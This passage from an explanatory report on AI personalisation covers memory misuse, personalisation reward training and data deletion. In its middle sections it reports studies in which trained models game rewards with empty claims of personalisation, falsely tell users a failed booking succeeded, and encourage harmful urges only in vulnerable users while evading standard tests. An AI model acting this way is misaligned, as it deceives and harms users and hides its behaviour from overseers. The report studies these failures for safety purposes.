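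Models differ greatly in how often they misuse irrelevant memories. On PersistBench's 200 cases of such memories, failure rates ranged from 4 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 91 per cent for a version of Qwen3, with a median of 53 per cent. Avoiding this misuse can make a model less useful, since GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 2 per cent, but it misused irrelevant memories in 18 per cent.

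Some assistants also accept false memories as real. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this with questions that refer to plausible memories the assistant doesn't have.

### How training rewards a show of personalisation

Both routes can produce this fault. A profile in the prompt gives the model details to mention, and training can reward it for mentioning them. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with an ordinary reward model learned to end its answers with a note claiming that it had considered the user's background. The note raised the score although the answer had barely improved.

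In one example, a robotics manager called Xiaoling asks for hotel restaurants with light meals near an exhibition in Shanghai. Only her taste in food and her wish to stay near the venue are relevant to the choice, but the answer uses her name, mentions her Tesla, compares a restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of servo motors, and ends with "This response fully takes into account the user's professional background".

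The remedy is to have the reward model explain what is wrong and let the assistant correct it:

1. The assistant answers a question, using the user's profile.
2. The reward model writes a critique and scores the answer from −5 to +5 for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness.
3. The assistant revises its answer in the light of the critique.
4. The reward model scores the revised answer too.
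5. Training uses the original answers and a selection of the revised ones.

The total score is

0.35 × helpfulness + 0.40 × personalisation + 0.25 × naturalness

Suppose the answer to Xiaoling scores 3 for helpfulness, 4 for personalisation and −4 for naturalness. Its weighted total is 1.05 + 1.6 − 1 = 1.65. A revision that keeps the restaurants near the venue and drops the car and the motors might score 4 on all three, for a weighted total of 4. The assistant therefore receives a specific improvement to its answer as well as a low score.

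The table compares three versions of a model with seven billion weights. GPT-4.1 compared their answers with GPT-4o's, and the researchers adjusted the results so that longer answers had no advantage.

| Training | Wins against GPT-4o | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 51.8 per cent | 995 tokens |
| Reward model that writes critiques | 59.5 per cent | 409 tokens |
| Critiques and revised answers | 64.1 per cent | 447 tokens |

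Most of the improvement came from replacing the ordinary reward model with one that wrote critiques. The two had similar accuracy on a fixed benchmark, 78.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 80.6 for the other, so the benchmark results were little guide to how easily training would exploit the ordinary model. Choosing revised answers at random also worked better than choosing those with the highest scores.

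GPT-4.1 agreed with three human experts about as well as they agreed with each other, though the experts were also judging answers written for someone else.

### Why a reward for approval can lead to manipulation

Sycophancy may be only a mild form of what a model can learn when its reward is the user's approval. The argument runs as follows:

1. A user's approval depends on the answer, but also on what the user knows, believes and feels.
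2. A model can therefore gain approval by serving the user well, or by hiding a mistake, encouraging a bad idea or changing what the user wants.
3. Information about users helps the model to tell where each of these will work.
4. If the model tries such a tactic during training and it pays, training will reinforce it. The model needs no intention to manipulate.

Personalisation matters most in the third step. Suppose 98 per cent of users approve of honest advice 80 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 10 per cent of the time. The other 2 per cent are vulnerable, and approve of honest advice 30 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 90 per cent of the time. Average approval is 79.0 per cent if the model gives everyone honest advice and 11.6 per cent if it gives everyone harmful encouragement. It is highest, at 80.2 per cent, if the model gives harmful encouragement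 only to the vulnerable users, who are the people it can harm most, and honest advice to everyone else.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behaviour in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a flight-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a chatbot therapist about urges such as drug use. When only 2 per cent of these users would reward encouragement to act on them, the model learned to identify and encourage those users while giving the rest suitable advice.

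Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that a judge considered harmful stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of travelling. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. The one-attribute test for stereotyping would suit this behaviour better, varying only the user's dependence on the chatbot.

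Williams and colleagues designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable, so the experiment shows how training can affect a model's behaviour towards users who give such ratings, but doesn't measure how common those users are. They expected the problem to be worse if each user had a separate adapter. Post-hoc methods would therefore also be at risk if developers trained the adapters on user approval.

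Meta later trained models on approval from real users, with milder results. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model to predict whether a user would mark a response with a heart, which users did for about one message in a thousand. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, then tested the trained models on users of Meta's chatbot. Users gave 9.7 per cent more hearts when the heart reward had a small weight, and 28 per cent more when it had a larger one.

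The models' tone became more positive and bubbly. When training put too much weight on hearts, a model added closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often give hearts at the end of a conversation. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. This confirms that a model can learn to win approval without becoming more useful. Meta trained one model for everybody and compared average rates, so the experiment wasn't designed to detect whether a model targeted particular users.

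A developer can also make a model manipulative through its prompt, without any training. *CogManip* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted towards emotional control when prompted to pursue goals such as steering the user to a particular option or making the user more dependent. An assistant with such a prompt could also use a detailed profile of the user to choose which emotions to appeal to.

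*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether those techniques change what people believe and do. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. Both measurements are needed because a model that uses manipulative techniques more often may not be more successful at changing beliefs or behaviour.

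### Whether a reward for accurate inference is safer

Advocates of learned personalisation can reply that this argument applies to rewards for approval, and that developers can instead reward a model for inferring the user's preferences correctly. CURIO's main rewards and RLPA's profile reward work this way. Flattering or persuading the simulated user doesn't change the hidden profile, so it earns no reward by itself. A PLUS summary can't influence the past choices it is scored on either.

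This protection depends on keeping the right answer beyond the model's influence. With CURIO's entropy reward, the model could influence the answer, and the result was a teacher that steered students towards one type. A live system rewarded for predicting Tom's next choice could similarly earn more reward by making him more predictable. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, which favours training on individual preferences, warns of a related danger, "preference laundering". Over a long period, a system might shift users' preferences to suit its owner and then appear to be giving them what they want.

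Accurate inference can also increase mirroring. Jain and colleagues asked the students to rate, on a four-point scale, how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Access to a student's conversations made no significant difference by itself. But each additional point of accuracy in the model's guess at a student's politics, on a five-point scale, went with a rating 0.20 higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 higher for GPT 4.1 Mini. Rewarding accurate inference removes one incentive to manipulate, but developers still need a separate reward or rule for how the model uses what it has inferred.

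### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memories that ChatGPT had saved about real users. The 80 participants, mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained their ChatGPT records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to the study. The records contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the participants.

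ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of the memories without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased in other ways.

GPT-4o then classified the contents. It labelled 28 per cent of memories as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7 per cent as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health. About a third of participants had health information stored, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time.

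It found psychological information in 52 per cent of memories, and agreement with the annotators on this category was 93 per cent. Most of it concerned what people wanted, but one memory recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Such notes could help an assistant give considerate advice, but a manipulative system would need the same information.

The memories were mostly faithful to what users had said. The researchers classed 84 per cent as directly grounded in the user's own text, based on matching words. In a separate check, GPT-4o judged that 77 per cent stated or paraphrased something the user had said, 14 per cent were reasonable inferences, and 9 per cent had weak or no support. For example, a request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana". Some memories that appeared unsupported may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o couldn't see.

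Dash and colleagues also trained models to reword a message before the user sends it. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94 per cent of the reworded messages no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. The user still gets an answer, but the assistant can't tailor it to someone who is trying to quit.

### Inspecting and deleting what a system has learned

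How easily Tom can check or remove information depends on where the system keeps it.

| Where the information is | Inspecting it | Removing one fact | Removing everything about Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Read them | Delete the note and its sources | Delete his notes and records |
| Tom's own adapter | Test how it changes answers | Retrain it without the relevant records | Delete the adapter and his records |
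| Shared weights trained on his data | Test the model's answers | Retrain the shared model | Retrain the shared model without his data |
| Shared weights trained only on simulated users | Read the notes or conversation that the model uses | Delete the relevant text | Delete his notes and records |

Text is the only form Tom can check for himself, provided the company shows him all of it. No single number in an adapter means "first-time buyer". Researchers can sometimes read a model's estimate of a user from its activations, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did, but they have to know what to look for.

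An adapter is a separate file, so it is easy to delete. Correcting it is harder because the developer must find every record that taught it the unwanted fact, then retrain it on Tom's other records. Retraining costs about 4 cents at the prices assumed earlier, but the developer must have kept those other records. If Tom's data also helped to train a common starting point, as in Meta-LoRA, deleting his adapter does not remove that contribution.

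Tom's contribution is hardest to remove from shared weights, because training mixes it with the influence of many other people. The only certain way to remove it is to repeat the training without his data. CAPE's belief model is an exception among trained systems because it is small enough to refit quickly.

Methods such as RLPA and CURIO avoid this problem by training on simulated users rather than real conversations, so whatever the model learns about Tom stays in the conversation or in a written profile.

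A fact deleted from a personalised system's memory can return. If a user deletes a note about their diabetes but keeps old chats about blood sugar, the system may infer the condition again and write a new note.
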